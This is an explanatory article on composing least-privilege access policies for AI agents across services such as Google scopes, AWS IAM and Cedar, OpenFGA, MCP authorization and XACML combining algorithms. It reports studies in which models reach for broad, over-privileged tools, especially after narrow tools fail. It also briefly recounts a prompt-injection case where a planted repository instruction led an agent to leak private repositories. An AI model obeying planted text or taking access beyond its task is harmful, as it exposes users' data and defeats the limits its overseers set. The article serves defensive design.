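# Composing least-privilege policies for AI agents across services with different permission models

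## What an agent's permissions are, and what it means to compose them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by operating other software. It may search a mailbox, query a database or edit a file, and each system it uses has its own rules about who may do what. Composing a least-privilege policy for an agent means combining those rules with the decisions of the user and the user's employer into one policy that lets the agent do its task and nothing more. Much of the theory is decades older than language models, because the same problem arose when companies merged and when databases were linked.

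### How an agent reaches a service

The user states a task in ordinary language. The program around the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model writes a structured call to one of them, and the program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, where it affects the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop.

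Many tools act on a service that somebody else runs, so the call must carry a credential. Typically this is a token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof that its holder has certain permissions. The service checks the request against the credential and its own rules, then performs the operation or refuses it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that these controls were designed for people and ordinary services, and that the model choosing the calls usually has no information about what the credential allows.

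A valid credential also shows only that someone authorised the agent to use the service, not whether the user wanted a particular call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. Planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments written by the model all come between the user's request and the action.

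### Permission, authority, grant, policy

A permission is a unit of a policy that allows one kind of operation on some resources, such as reading the files in one folder. Authority is wider and covers everything an agent can read, change or cause with the permissions it holds. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) illustrates why the two differ with the question of whether a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, and also whether O'Hara can change that list, or change who may change it, and so on.

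A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user has approved for an agent's task, along with any conditions on its use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the word in roughly this way, though other writers call any decision that confers permissions a grant. A policy is a rule or set of rules that maps an access request to a decision. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) describes a request as naming a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource and an environment, which covers facts such as the time of day or what the subject did earlier. The decision is often permit or deny, but other decisions are possible, and they become important when several policies are combined.

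Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only what Saltzer and Schroeder call "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They support it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Practice falls well short of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. In their running example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older kind of token whose "repo" scope (a scope is a named bundle of operations) covers every repository the user can reach. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, but summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. The extra access is dangerous because agents read text written by strangers. In one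 reported case, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which needs write access.

### Why an agent that picks its own steps strains the principle

The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of things, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and blocks access to everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the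 instruction, and it becomes wrong as soon as the user asks for a summary of the issue instead.

Knowing the task doesn't determine which permissions an agent needs either, since there may be several ways to do it. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan is more intrusive, but it may need all of its permissions. A tool that trims permissions to fit that plan would then remove nothing, even though choosing the first plan would have avoided the excess access.

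Models also don't reliably choose a narrow tool when one would suffice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. Six models chose a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios, and three did so in under 10%. Failures made this more common. When the narrow tools returned temporary errors, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

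Labelling tools with their privilege only partly fixes this. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models with each tool's privilege shown in its description. The labels cut premature use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed it until each narrow tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the model finished 51.1% of scenarios without any broad tool, up from 18.8%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date. But a preference that gives way after two error messages is not a reliable security limit, so a policy outside the model has to enforce the limit.

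### The staffing summary

Suppose an operations director asks an assistant to email Lena Ortiz, a manager at the same company, a summary of planned and actual staffing costs by team. The planned costs are in a spreadsheet in the company's document service. To work out the actual costs, the assistant must read the salary column of one table in a cloud database. Under company rules, salary figures must not leave the company.

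| Step | Service | What the grant allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the staffing plan | Document service | Reading one spreadsheet | Other files, and any edit |
| Get the actual costs | Cloud database | Read queries on one table | Other tables, and any change to the records |
| Send the summary | Mail service | Mail to Lena Ortiz's company address | Every other recipient |

The director can say all this in two sentences, but someone has to express it in a different permission language for each of the three services, and the salary rule may not be expressible in any of them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user who must translate protection needs into a radically different specification language "will make errors", and this one task requires three such translations.

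### Three conditions for a coherent policy

The question is whether the rules that apply to such a task can be combined into a policy that allows nothing outside the grant (containment), allows enough to finish the task (sufficiency), and gives one definite answer to every request (definiteness).

Earlier work on linking separately run computer systems set requirements similar to containment and sufficiency. *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1993) defines two principles for joining systems. The principle of autonomy requires that any access permitted within an individual system remain permitted after the systems are joined, and the principle of security requires that any access not permitted within an individual system remain denied. Both principles compare the joined system with what each system allowed before, whereas an agent's policy is compared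 with the grant. Sufficiency is also weaker than autonomy, because the policy needs to allow only one workable way to do the task, not everything the user could do. In Zhou and Zhang's notation, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires, the policy must allow all of *A*(π) for at least one plan of adequate quality.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that correctly records a grant to send one summary to one person, then turns it into a credential with a generic permission to send mail. If that happened to the staffing summary, containment would fail because the assistant could also send a message to a competitor. The assistant could still do its job, and every request would still get a clear answer. The mail service would make no mistake in allowing the message, since nobody gave it the restriction on recipients.

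Sufficiency fails if a cautious administrator protects the salaries by blocking all mail from any agent that has read the salary column. Nothing outside the grant can happen, and no request is left in doubt, but the summary never reaches Lena Ortiz. A policy that denies everything would also meet those two conditions. Users tend to notice this kind of failure and complain. If the administrator responds by granting a broader permission, that restores sufficiency but breaks containment.

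Definiteness can fail in two ways, and Tschantz and Krishnamurthi define a property that rules out each. A policy language is deterministic if no request ever gets two different decisions, and total if every request gets at least one. Suppose the director's grant permits mail to Lena Ortiz at any hour, the IT department denies automated mail after six in the evening, and nobody has decided which rule prevails. A message at eight in the evening is then both permitted and denied, which is a conflict. The assistant can still do the task in the morning, and the conflict doesn't let it do anything outside the grant. If the assistant instead asks for the spreadsheet's earlier versions, which it doesn't need and which no rule mentions, every component policy returns "not applicable", leaving a coverage gap. If a rule depends on a missing fact, such as whether an address belongs to an employee when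 the staff directory is down, the answer is "indeterminate".

When a policy doesn't cover a request, the program that receives it must still carry it out or refuse it, and carrying it out turns a gap in the policy into a breach of containment. Saltzer and Schroeder advised refusing by default, because a mistaken refusal comes to light quickly while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed. That advice is sound, but the default should be applied only after the policies have been combined. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi note that when two departments' policies are joined, one wants to know which requests a department means to prohibit and which it has no view on. Marking every uncovered request "deny" beforehand destroys that information, and a department with no interest in the spreadsheet could end up vetoing access to it.

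None of the three conditions guarantees that the grant itself was limited to what the task needs. If the director approves access to the whole database because the approval screen has no narrower option, a policy that allows exactly that access is contained, sufficient and definite, but it still violates least privilege.

### Several rulers over one request, or several services with one each

Composing policies can mean two different jobs, depending on whether the policies apply to the same requests, and confusing the two jobs causes a lot of trouble.

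In shared jurisdiction, several authorities rule on the same request. When the assistant queries the staff table, the team that runs the database, the human resources department and the security office may each have a rule about that query. *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, 2000) objects to approaches that assume a single, complete specification, because restrictions often come from different sources, as they do here. Composing policies in this case means turning several answers into one, usually with a combining algorithm, which is a fixed rule such as "any denial wins".

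Under separate jurisdiction, each service controls access to its own resources. The document service controls access to the spreadsheet, the database to the table, and the mail service to the message. No request goes to more than one service, so their decisions cannot conflict and no combining algorithm is needed. Composing the policies means expressing one grant as three sets of permissions, then checking what those permissions allow when one agent holds them all.

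That check is necessary because systems that don't contradict each other can still produce a violation when combined. Gong and Qian imagine a research organisation in which Alice may read Bob's files but Bob may not read hers. A corporation buys the organisation. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to the vice president, Charles, and can read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. If someone also lets Bob read Diana's files, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, although his own organisation still forbids it.

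Separate services can have jurisdiction over the same action, so you can't tell which kind of composition you need by counting services. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes a design for authorising an agent's actions at the moment they take effect. An approval service grants permission, a resource service tracks versions, and an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agent's work, records whether a given worker may proceed. All three bear on the same action, so they share jurisdiction over it. The design requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect, and it doesn't let valid fragments of several failed justifications be combined into an approval that no owner gave.

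The staffing summary involves both jobs. Each of the three services has a policy that covers only that service, while the director's grant and the company's rules also apply to all three. If the company routes the agent's calls through a gateway, a program that checks each tool call before the service receives it, the outgoing message must satisfy both the gateway's policy and the mail service's.

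The salary rule fits neither job neatly because it has to hold across two services that each have only half the relevant information. The database can check which column a query reads, but not where the figures go afterwards. The mail service has the recipient's address, but no record of where the numbers in the message came from. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information". In their similar example, a person gives income details to a tax adviser, who must not pass them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

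## How permission models differ from one service to the next

Each of the three services in the staffing summary supports only the kinds of rule its designers built in. If the mail service's rules can't specify a recipient, an administrator can't limit who the agent emails from within that service. Most services an agent is likely to use follow one of five permission models or mix several of them.

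### Access lists and roles

An access list belongs to a resource and names the people and programs that may use it. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can give to someone. BigQuery, Google's cloud database, combines the two. The administrator chooses a role, a principal (the person, group or program that receives it) and where it applies. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to security and access controls in BigQuery*, a role granted on a project covers all the BigQuery resources inside it, while a role granted on one dataset, a collection of tables, doesn't give access to the rest of the project.

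One such rule gives a principal the READER role on a dataset, which, according to Google Cloud's *Basic roles and permissions*, allows reading and querying. To run a query for the staffing summary, the assistant also needs permission to start a job. Google Cloud's *BigQuery IAM roles and permissions* lists that permission under a separate role, Job User, which covers jobs within a project. If an administrator forgets to grant it, the assistant can access the salaries but can't total them. Granting too much access is easier to miss, because a dataset role also covers tables that colleagues add later, so the assistant's access can grow without anyone changing its permissions.

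Google Cloud has deny rules too. Under its *Deny policies*, these rules block chosen permissions whatever roles the principal holds. Administrators can attach the rules only to an organisation, folder or project, so to single out one resource they have to tag resources and write a condition that refers to the tags.

### OAuth scopes

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to part of an account without handing over the password. The application sends the user to an authorization server, which displays the requested scopes and issues an access token if the user approves them. The application attaches the token to each request. The token can't give the application more access than the user has.

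Gmail's scope for sending mail, `gmail.send`, which Google describes only as "Send email on your behalf", cannot limit the recipients or the number of messages. In Google's list of scopes for Sheets, `spreadsheets.readonly` grants read access to all of the user's spreadsheets. The narrower `drive.file` covers only files the user opens with the application, but it also allows editing and deleting them. No scope on the list grants read-only access to a single file or limits access to a single sheet within a file.

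Scopes also only add access, so a user can't approve "all my files except payroll" unless the service has defined a scope with that meaning. Some scopes include others, and the research system MiniScope uses this ordering to find smaller sets of scopes. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets requests carry structured details as well as scope names, but only where the service supports it.

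### Rules with conditions and explicit denies

Attribute-based policies, in the definition Surapani and colleagues use, evaluate attributes of the subject, object, action and environment. IAM, the access control system of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a large example. AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES*, which covers Amazon's email-sending service, includes a sample policy that lets a user send mail only if every address in the To, CC and BCC lines is at example.com. With Lena Ortiz's address in place of the example.com pattern, the condition would express the director's limit exactly, which no Gmail scope can do. The condition works for only two sending operations, though, so a policy that also allowed bulk mail would need another restriction.

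AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls this an implicit denial, as distinct from an explicit denial, in which a matching "Deny" rule overrides every allow. An administrator can try to confine an agent to a single task by having it take on a role for a limited session, with a session policy that narrows what the role allows. AWS usually refuses whatever the session policy doesn't allow, but AWS (2025) documents an exception. If a policy on the resource itself grants access directly to that session, an implicit denial in the session policy doesn't block it. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to write an explicit deny.

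Cedar, a policy language from AWS, has the same default and gives the same priority to denials. AWS used automated reasoning to prove both properties, and to prove that the order of policies never affects the decision. AWS uses Cedar to control the tools that agents reach through its AgentCore gateway, where rules can refer to the arguments of a tool call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that lets only a user named John use a refund tool, for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule printed underneath has a harmless mistake: it requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

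### Relationships and capabilities

Google built Zanzibar to handle permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube. It stores permissions as relationships between objects and users. The entry `doc:plan#viewer@group:operations#member` makes every member of the operations group a viewer of the document `plan`. OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, lets a designer add rules such as `define viewer: [user] or viewer from parent`, which makes anyone who can view a folder a viewer of the documents in it. To answer a request, the system looks for a chain of relationships that connects the user to the object.

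Chains make sharing convenient, but they also make access difficult to remove. If an administrator deletes the assistant's direct link to a document, the assistant may still have access through a group that can view the folder. A designer can exclude people with a clause such as `but not blocked`, but the model for that type of object has to include the clause.

In a capability system, anyone who holds a token has the permission it grants. Presigned links in S3, Amazon's storage service, work this way. Each link carries a signature and an expiry time, and allows one operation on one stored file. This suits an agent well because the link can't be used for any other file. The risk is that the agent can copy the link into an email, and the recipient can then use it. Macaroons, a more elaborate kind of token, let the holder add restrictions before passing them on.

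Most OAuth tokens share this weakness because they work for anyone who holds them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that someone who steals a token can make requests that look legitimate to the service.

### Where the models fail to line up

| Point of comparison | Roles (BigQuery) | OAuth scopes (Google) | Attribute rules (AWS IAM, Cedar) | Relationships (OpenFGA) | Capabilities (S3 links) |
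|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an administrator write a deny? | Yes, at project level or above | No | Yes, and it overrides any allow | Only as an exclusion in the model | No |
| What happens if no rule matches? | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Can a rule refer to arguments such as the recipient? | Rarely | No | Yes, if the service or gateway supplies them | Only if the model includes them | Only those fixed in the link |
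| Do permissions pass down? | Yes, from project to dataset to table | Broad scopes include narrower ones | Through groups and, in Cedar, hierarchies of resources | Yes, along chains | No, but the holder can share the link |
| Does the service recheck conditions after issuing the credential? | Yes | The user's own access, but not the choice of scopes | Yes | Yes | Expiry and the signer's own access |
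| Can the service distinguish the agent from its user? | If the agent has its own account | By application, if the service records it | If the agent has its own identity or the token names it | If the agent is a separate subject | No |

All five models refuse a request when no rule matches it, but a refusal alone doesn't show whether a rule prohibited the request or no rule covered it. Cedar returns DENY in both cases. A gateway that combines Cedar's decision with another system's would need to distinguish the two cases, for the reason Tschantz and Krishnamurthi gave about departments with no view on a request.

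Whether a service rechecks conditions on each request matters when circumstances change during a task. Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop sending mail at 6 p.m. An AWS policy can include a condition on the current time, which AWS evaluates on every request. A `gmail.send` token issued at 5:30 has no such condition, so it keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it.

The word "read" can grant different permissions in different services. Slack's `channels:read` scope lets an application view basic information about public channels. Reading the messages requires a different scope, `channels:history`, which covers only public channels that somebody has added the application to. In Google Drive, `drive.readonly` lets an application see and download all of the user's files. If a company applied the rule "the assistant may read" by matching scope names, the assistant could download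 everything in Drive but couldn't open any Slack messages. In Gmail, `gmail.metadata` reveals the headers of every message, including the sender and recipients, but not the body, while `gmail.readonly` covers messages and account settings.

### The staffing grant in three notations

In Google's scopes, the grant becomes `spreadsheets.readonly` for the plan and `gmail.send` for the message. BigQuery has no scope for a single table, so a role has to set that limit. But the token carries the director's own access, so cutting the director's roles down to one table would restrict the director as well as the assistant. The company would have to give the assistant its own account.

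A Cedar rule on a gateway can be much closer to the director's instructions. With invented names for the tool and gateway, the mail step looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail__send",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"staffing-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "director" &&
  context.input.to == "lena.ortiz@company.example"
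};
```

If the tool also accepts a CC line, this rule is too weak, because the assistant could address the message to Lena Ortiz and copy in a competitor. Whoever writes the rule has to know every argument that can add a recipient.

As relationships, the grant takes three entries:

```
spreadsheet:staffing-plan#reader@agent:staffing-assistant
table:staff#reader@agent:staffing-assistant
address:lena-ortiz#sender@agent:staffing-assistant
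```

The last entry treats an email address as an object that only certain senders may write to. The notation allows this, but the entry has no effect unless the mail service or a gateway checks it before sending a message.

| Part of the grant | Google scopes | Cedar at a gateway | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one spreadsheet without editing it | Cannot express: either all spreadsheets, or one with editing | Can express | Can express |
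| Query one table without changing it | Cannot express: needs a role | Depends on the tool's arguments | Can express |
| Send mail only to Lena Ortiz | Cannot express | Can express, if the rule covers every recipient field | Can express, if something checks each address |
| Keep salary figures inside the company | Cannot express | Cannot express directly | Cannot express |

A gateway can enforce only distinctions that are visible in a tool's arguments, so the Cedar entry for the database depends on how the tool takes its input. If the tool takes a table name as a separate argument, a rule can require the right one. If it takes a whole SQL query, the rule receives a string of text and can't reliably identify which tables the query reads.

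Cedar evaluates each rule using the request's principal, action and resource, plus any context and token data sent with it. It can't take an earlier query on the salary column into account unless the gateway records that query and adds it to the context. This limit may matter little for this task. If the assistant can email only Lena Ortiz's company address and has no other way to send data out, the recipient rule also keeps the salaries inside the company. That protection ends once the same assistant receives a second grant that lets it email outside addresses.

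### OAuth inside one company and between companies

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, finds that OAuth works well for managing agents within a single trust domain, where one organisation controls the identities and policies, and when the agent acts while its user is present. The paper's example is an assistant that queries a company's customer records, updates a project tracker and searches an internal knowledge base. All three systems rely on the same identity provider, the service that confirms who each employee is, so administrators can manage scopes and consent in one place.

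The gaps appear when the agent also needs an outside service, such as a market research provider, because the two organisations have no shared policy and neither can inspect the systems that vouch for the other's software. Gaps also appear when an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, because there is no clear mechanism for reducing scopes at each step in the chain. OAuth is also a poor fit for an agent that serves a team, since it assumes that one user approves access, and team members may have different permissions.

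A task may also run for hours after the user has gone home, then need an approval nobody foresaw. South recommends a protocol called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request to the user's phone or another device while the agent carries on with other work. But South also expects users to face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex. Approving everything in advance would avoid that but sacrifice least privilege.

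Services often can't distinguish an agent from its user. South reports that many log an agent's request as if the user had made it, so an investigator can't later establish which of them acted. An OAuth token can include an `act` claim, a field that names the party acting for the user, but this helps only if the service receives that information. South suggests that a gateway could accept a detailed agent token and exchange it for the simple key that an older service expects. The older service still wouldn't receive the agent's identity, so any rule that treats agents and users differently would have to run at the gateway.

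According to South, agents that operate a web browser avoid these controls altogether because they work through the same pages a person would use and never present a token with scopes.

### What the Model Context Protocol now requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and South considers it the most widely adopted one. An MCP server offers tools, often as a front for another service, and an MCP client in the agent's program calls them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, so MCP's rules on permissions affect many agents.

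*Authorization* (2026) sets out the current Model Context Protocol's optional authorization rules, which build on OAuth 2.1. They apply to servers that clients reach over the web. A local server that communicates with the client through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means whatever key somebody has stored there.

For web servers, the specification requires the client to name the server it wants to use and the server to reject any token meant for a different one. A server that calls another service must get a separate token for it and must never forward the client's. These rules prevent one service from reusing a token at another, but they don't require the second token to be as narrow as the first. An MCP mail server could issue the assistant a token that only allows email to Lena Ortiz while itself holding `gmail.send`.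 Only the server's own code would then enforce the limit on recipients.

The specification is less strict about how much a token allows. When a client first contacts a server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes the request needs, and the client should ask for those. If the reply doesn't list any, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. The advertised list is supposed to be minimal, but whoever runs the server decides how long it is.

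If the client later needs more scopes, the server refuses the request and lists the missing ones. The client should then ask for a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An assistant that reads a file in the morning and edits one at noon will therefore hold both permissions in the afternoon, even if the afternoon's task is only to read. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back. The specification recommends this procedure but doesn't require it, so a developer could keep a separate token for each task instead.

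The specification lets a server require different scopes depending on the arguments of a request, which could help with the staffing summary. A mail server could define a scope for a single recipient and require it when the assistant tries to write to her. But the specification doesn't standardise the names or meanings of such scopes, so another mail server could do it differently or not at all.

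The July 2026 revision fixed one weakness South had identified. Earlier versions relied on dynamic client registration, which let any program register itself and created large numbers of clients that nobody could trace to a responsible organisation. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates this in favour of metadata that each client publishes at a web address. It also forbids clients to reuse their credentials with a different authorization server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reviews six such changes and concludes that they apply established OAuth practice and add no fundamentally new concepts. This limits policy composition, because clients still request permissions as named scopes.

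Companies can also use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension that lets the company's identity provider decide which MCP servers each employee's client may use. The client proves the employee's identity to the provider, receives a signed statement, and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's own authorization server. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

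This addresses part of South's cross-domain problem, since an outside service can now accept a decision from the customer's identity provider. The service still has to translate that decision into its own permissions, and the customer depends on that translation. According to the extension's documentation, revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately. But in the procedure it describes, the identity provider checks company policy before the client gets its token, and later tool calls go straight to the server.

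## Combining several decisions and settling conflicts

When the director, the IT department and the security office all have rules about outgoing mail, a gateway that checks the assistant's messages has to combine the results of those rules into one decision.

### Why two answers are too few

In the simplest design, each policy returns yes or no. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises how a program that guards a resource queries a service that evaluates policies. The service returns true or false, and a failed evaluation counts as false.

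With only two values, a department that bans a message and a department with no view on it both return false, which is the loss of information that Tschantz and Krishnamurthi warned about. No method of combining the answers can get both cases right. Requiring every answer to be true gives a veto to each department with no view, and requiring only one lets any department's approval override a ban. The API lets a response include a reason, but each implementation decides the format and meaning of its reasons.

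XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, has four answers. Here is how each might arise when the assistant tries to email Lena Ortiz at 8 p.m.:

| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | A rule that allows the request applies | The director's grant allows mail to her at any hour |
| Not applicable | The policy has no rule for the request | The database team has rules only about tables |
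| Deny | A rule that forbids the request applies | The IT department bans automated mail after 6 p.m. |
| Indeterminate | An error prevented the evaluation | The security office bans mail to non-employees, and the staff directory is down |

### What a failed evaluation might have been

An XACML rule has an effect (permit or deny), a target that selects the requests it concerns, and sometimes a condition. If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the target doesn't match, or the condition is false, the rule is not applicable. An error in either part makes the answer indeterminate, and version 3.0 also records what the answer could have been without the error:

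- Indeterminate{D} could have been deny, but not permit.
- Indeterminate{P} could have been permit, but not deny.
- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

The security office's rule can only deny, so its failure gives Indeterminate{D}. A policy with both permit and deny rules can fail as Indeterminate{DP}. These labels let the software ignore errors that couldn't have changed the result. If one policy permits a request and another fails with Indeterminate{P}, the failed policy could not have denied it. The labels are internal, and the gateway receives only "indeterminate".

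XACML doesn't always treat a missing value as an error. Suppose a rule denies mail if the directory lists the recipient as external, and the directory is working but has no entry for the address. By default, XACML treats the missing value as an empty list, so the comparison is false and the rule is not applicable. If the rule marks the value as required, the result is Indeterminate{D} instead. The default is safe for permit rules, where a missing value leads to less access, but for deny rules it leads to more access, which an attacker who can withhold the value may exploit.

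When a required fact is missing, the service that evaluates the policies can name it in its response. The gateway can then look up the fact and resend the request.

### Six combining algorithms

OASIS defines six main algorithms for combining answers:

- **Deny-overrides** returns deny if any policy denies. It returns permit if some policy permits and no other policy denies or might have denied.
- **Permit-overrides** is the mirror image, with permit taking priority.
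- **First-applicable** goes through the policies in order and returns the first answer other than "not applicable". If that answer is an error, the result is indeterminate.
- **Only-one-applicable** returns the answer of the one policy whose target matches the request. If several match, the result is indeterminate, even if they all agree.
- **Deny-unless-permit** returns permit if any policy permits, and deny in every other case.
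- **Permit-unless-deny** returns deny if any policy denies, and permit in every other case.

Only-one-applicable treats any overlap between policies as a mistake, which makes sense if each policy is supposed to cover its own set of resources. OASIS removed it in a 2024 draft of XACML 4.0. XACML's planned successor, described in *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), also omits it but keeps the four answers and the other five algorithms.

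For the two override algorithms, a "not applicable" answer never changes the result, and two identical answers give that same answer. The remaining pairs combine as follows:

| One answer | Other answer | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Permit | Indeterminate{P} | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit |
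| Permit | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit |
| Deny | Indeterminate{P} | Deny | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Deny | Indeterminate{D} | Deny | Deny |
| Deny | Indeterminate{DP} | Deny | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} |

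Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, argue that a standard written in English invites misreading, and they replace the answers with pairs of numbers. The first number is for deny and the second for permit. A 1 means that the effect applies, ½ that an error leaves it uncertain, and 0 that it doesn't apply. Permit is therefore [0, 1], and Indeterminate{D} is [½, 0]. To compute deny-overrides in this notation, let *d* be the largest deny number among the answers and *p* the largest permit number:

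```
if d = 1:  the result is [1, 0]
if d = ½:  the result is [½, min(p, ½)]
if d = 0:  the result is [0, p]
```

A permit and a failed ban give *d* = ½ and *p* = 1, so the result is [½, ½], which is Indeterminate{DP}. Swapping *d* and *p* throughout gives permit-overrides. Ramli and colleagues report that earlier formal versions of XACML, based on Belnap logic and D-algebra, give different results from the standard in some cases.

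When nothing goes wrong in the evaluation, sets are enough. Mejri and Yahyaoui (2016), in *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies*, describe a policy by the set *A* of requests it accepts and the set *D* of requests it denies. Any other request is not applicable. Two policies then combine like this:

| Priority | Requests accepted | Requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| To denials | (*A*₁ − *D*₂) ∪ (*A*₂ − *D*₁) | *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ |
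| To acceptances | *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ | (*D*₁ − *A*₂) ∪ (*D*₂ − *A*₁) |
| To the earlier policy | *A*₁ ∪ (*A*₂ − *D*₁) | *D*₁ ∪ (*D*₂ − *A*₁) |

Policy 1 is the director's grant, and policy 2 is the IT department's ban. If denials take priority, the assistant may email Lena Ortiz until 6 p.m., but if acceptances take priority, it may email her all night. Swapping the order of the policies can change only the last row.

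### One set of answers, six algorithms

The next table shows the result of each of the six algorithms for the 8 p.m. message, with the four answers in the order permit, not applicable, deny, indeterminate. It also shows the results for two other requests. One is made at 5 p.m., when the IT department's ban doesn't apply but the staff directory is still down. In the other, the assistant asks for earlier versions of the spreadsheet, and none of the four policies has a rule for that.

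| Algorithm | Mail at 8 p.m. | Mail at 5 p.m. | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

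The names can mislead. Deny-unless-permit lets the assistant send mail at 8 p.m. despite the IT department's ban, even though it sounds cautious. Permit-unless-deny enforces that ban, but it also lets the assistant read old versions that nobody approved, and it ignores the security office's ban whenever the directory is down. First-applicable gives results that depend on the order of the list. The 8 p.m. message gets a denial if the IT department's policy is first and an error if the security office's is first.

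Deny-overrides is the best of the six at preserving bans, because it never permits a request that some policy denied or might have denied. It is weak at reaching a definite decision, since two of its three results in the table are neither permit nor deny.

### What the gateway does with the result

OASIS describes three ways for a gateway to act on the combined answer. A deny-biased gateway allows a request only if the answer is "permit", and a permit-biased one refuses a request only if the answer is "deny". For a "base" gateway, the standard leaves the behaviour undefined when the answer is "not applicable" or "indeterminate", so two products that follow the standard could treat the same request differently.

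An administrator can also build the default into the policy by nesting one algorithm in another. The inner level combines all the departments' policies with deny-overrides. The outer level contains only that combined policy and uses deny-unless-permit. Every request then gets a permit or a deny, bans still override permits, and the default applies only after the departments' decisions are combined.

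A permit can come with an obligation, an action that the gateway must carry out, such as writing a log entry. If a deny-biased gateway can't carry it out, it must refuse the request. The enforced decision can therefore differ from the one the policies returned, so *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) treats it as a separate result.

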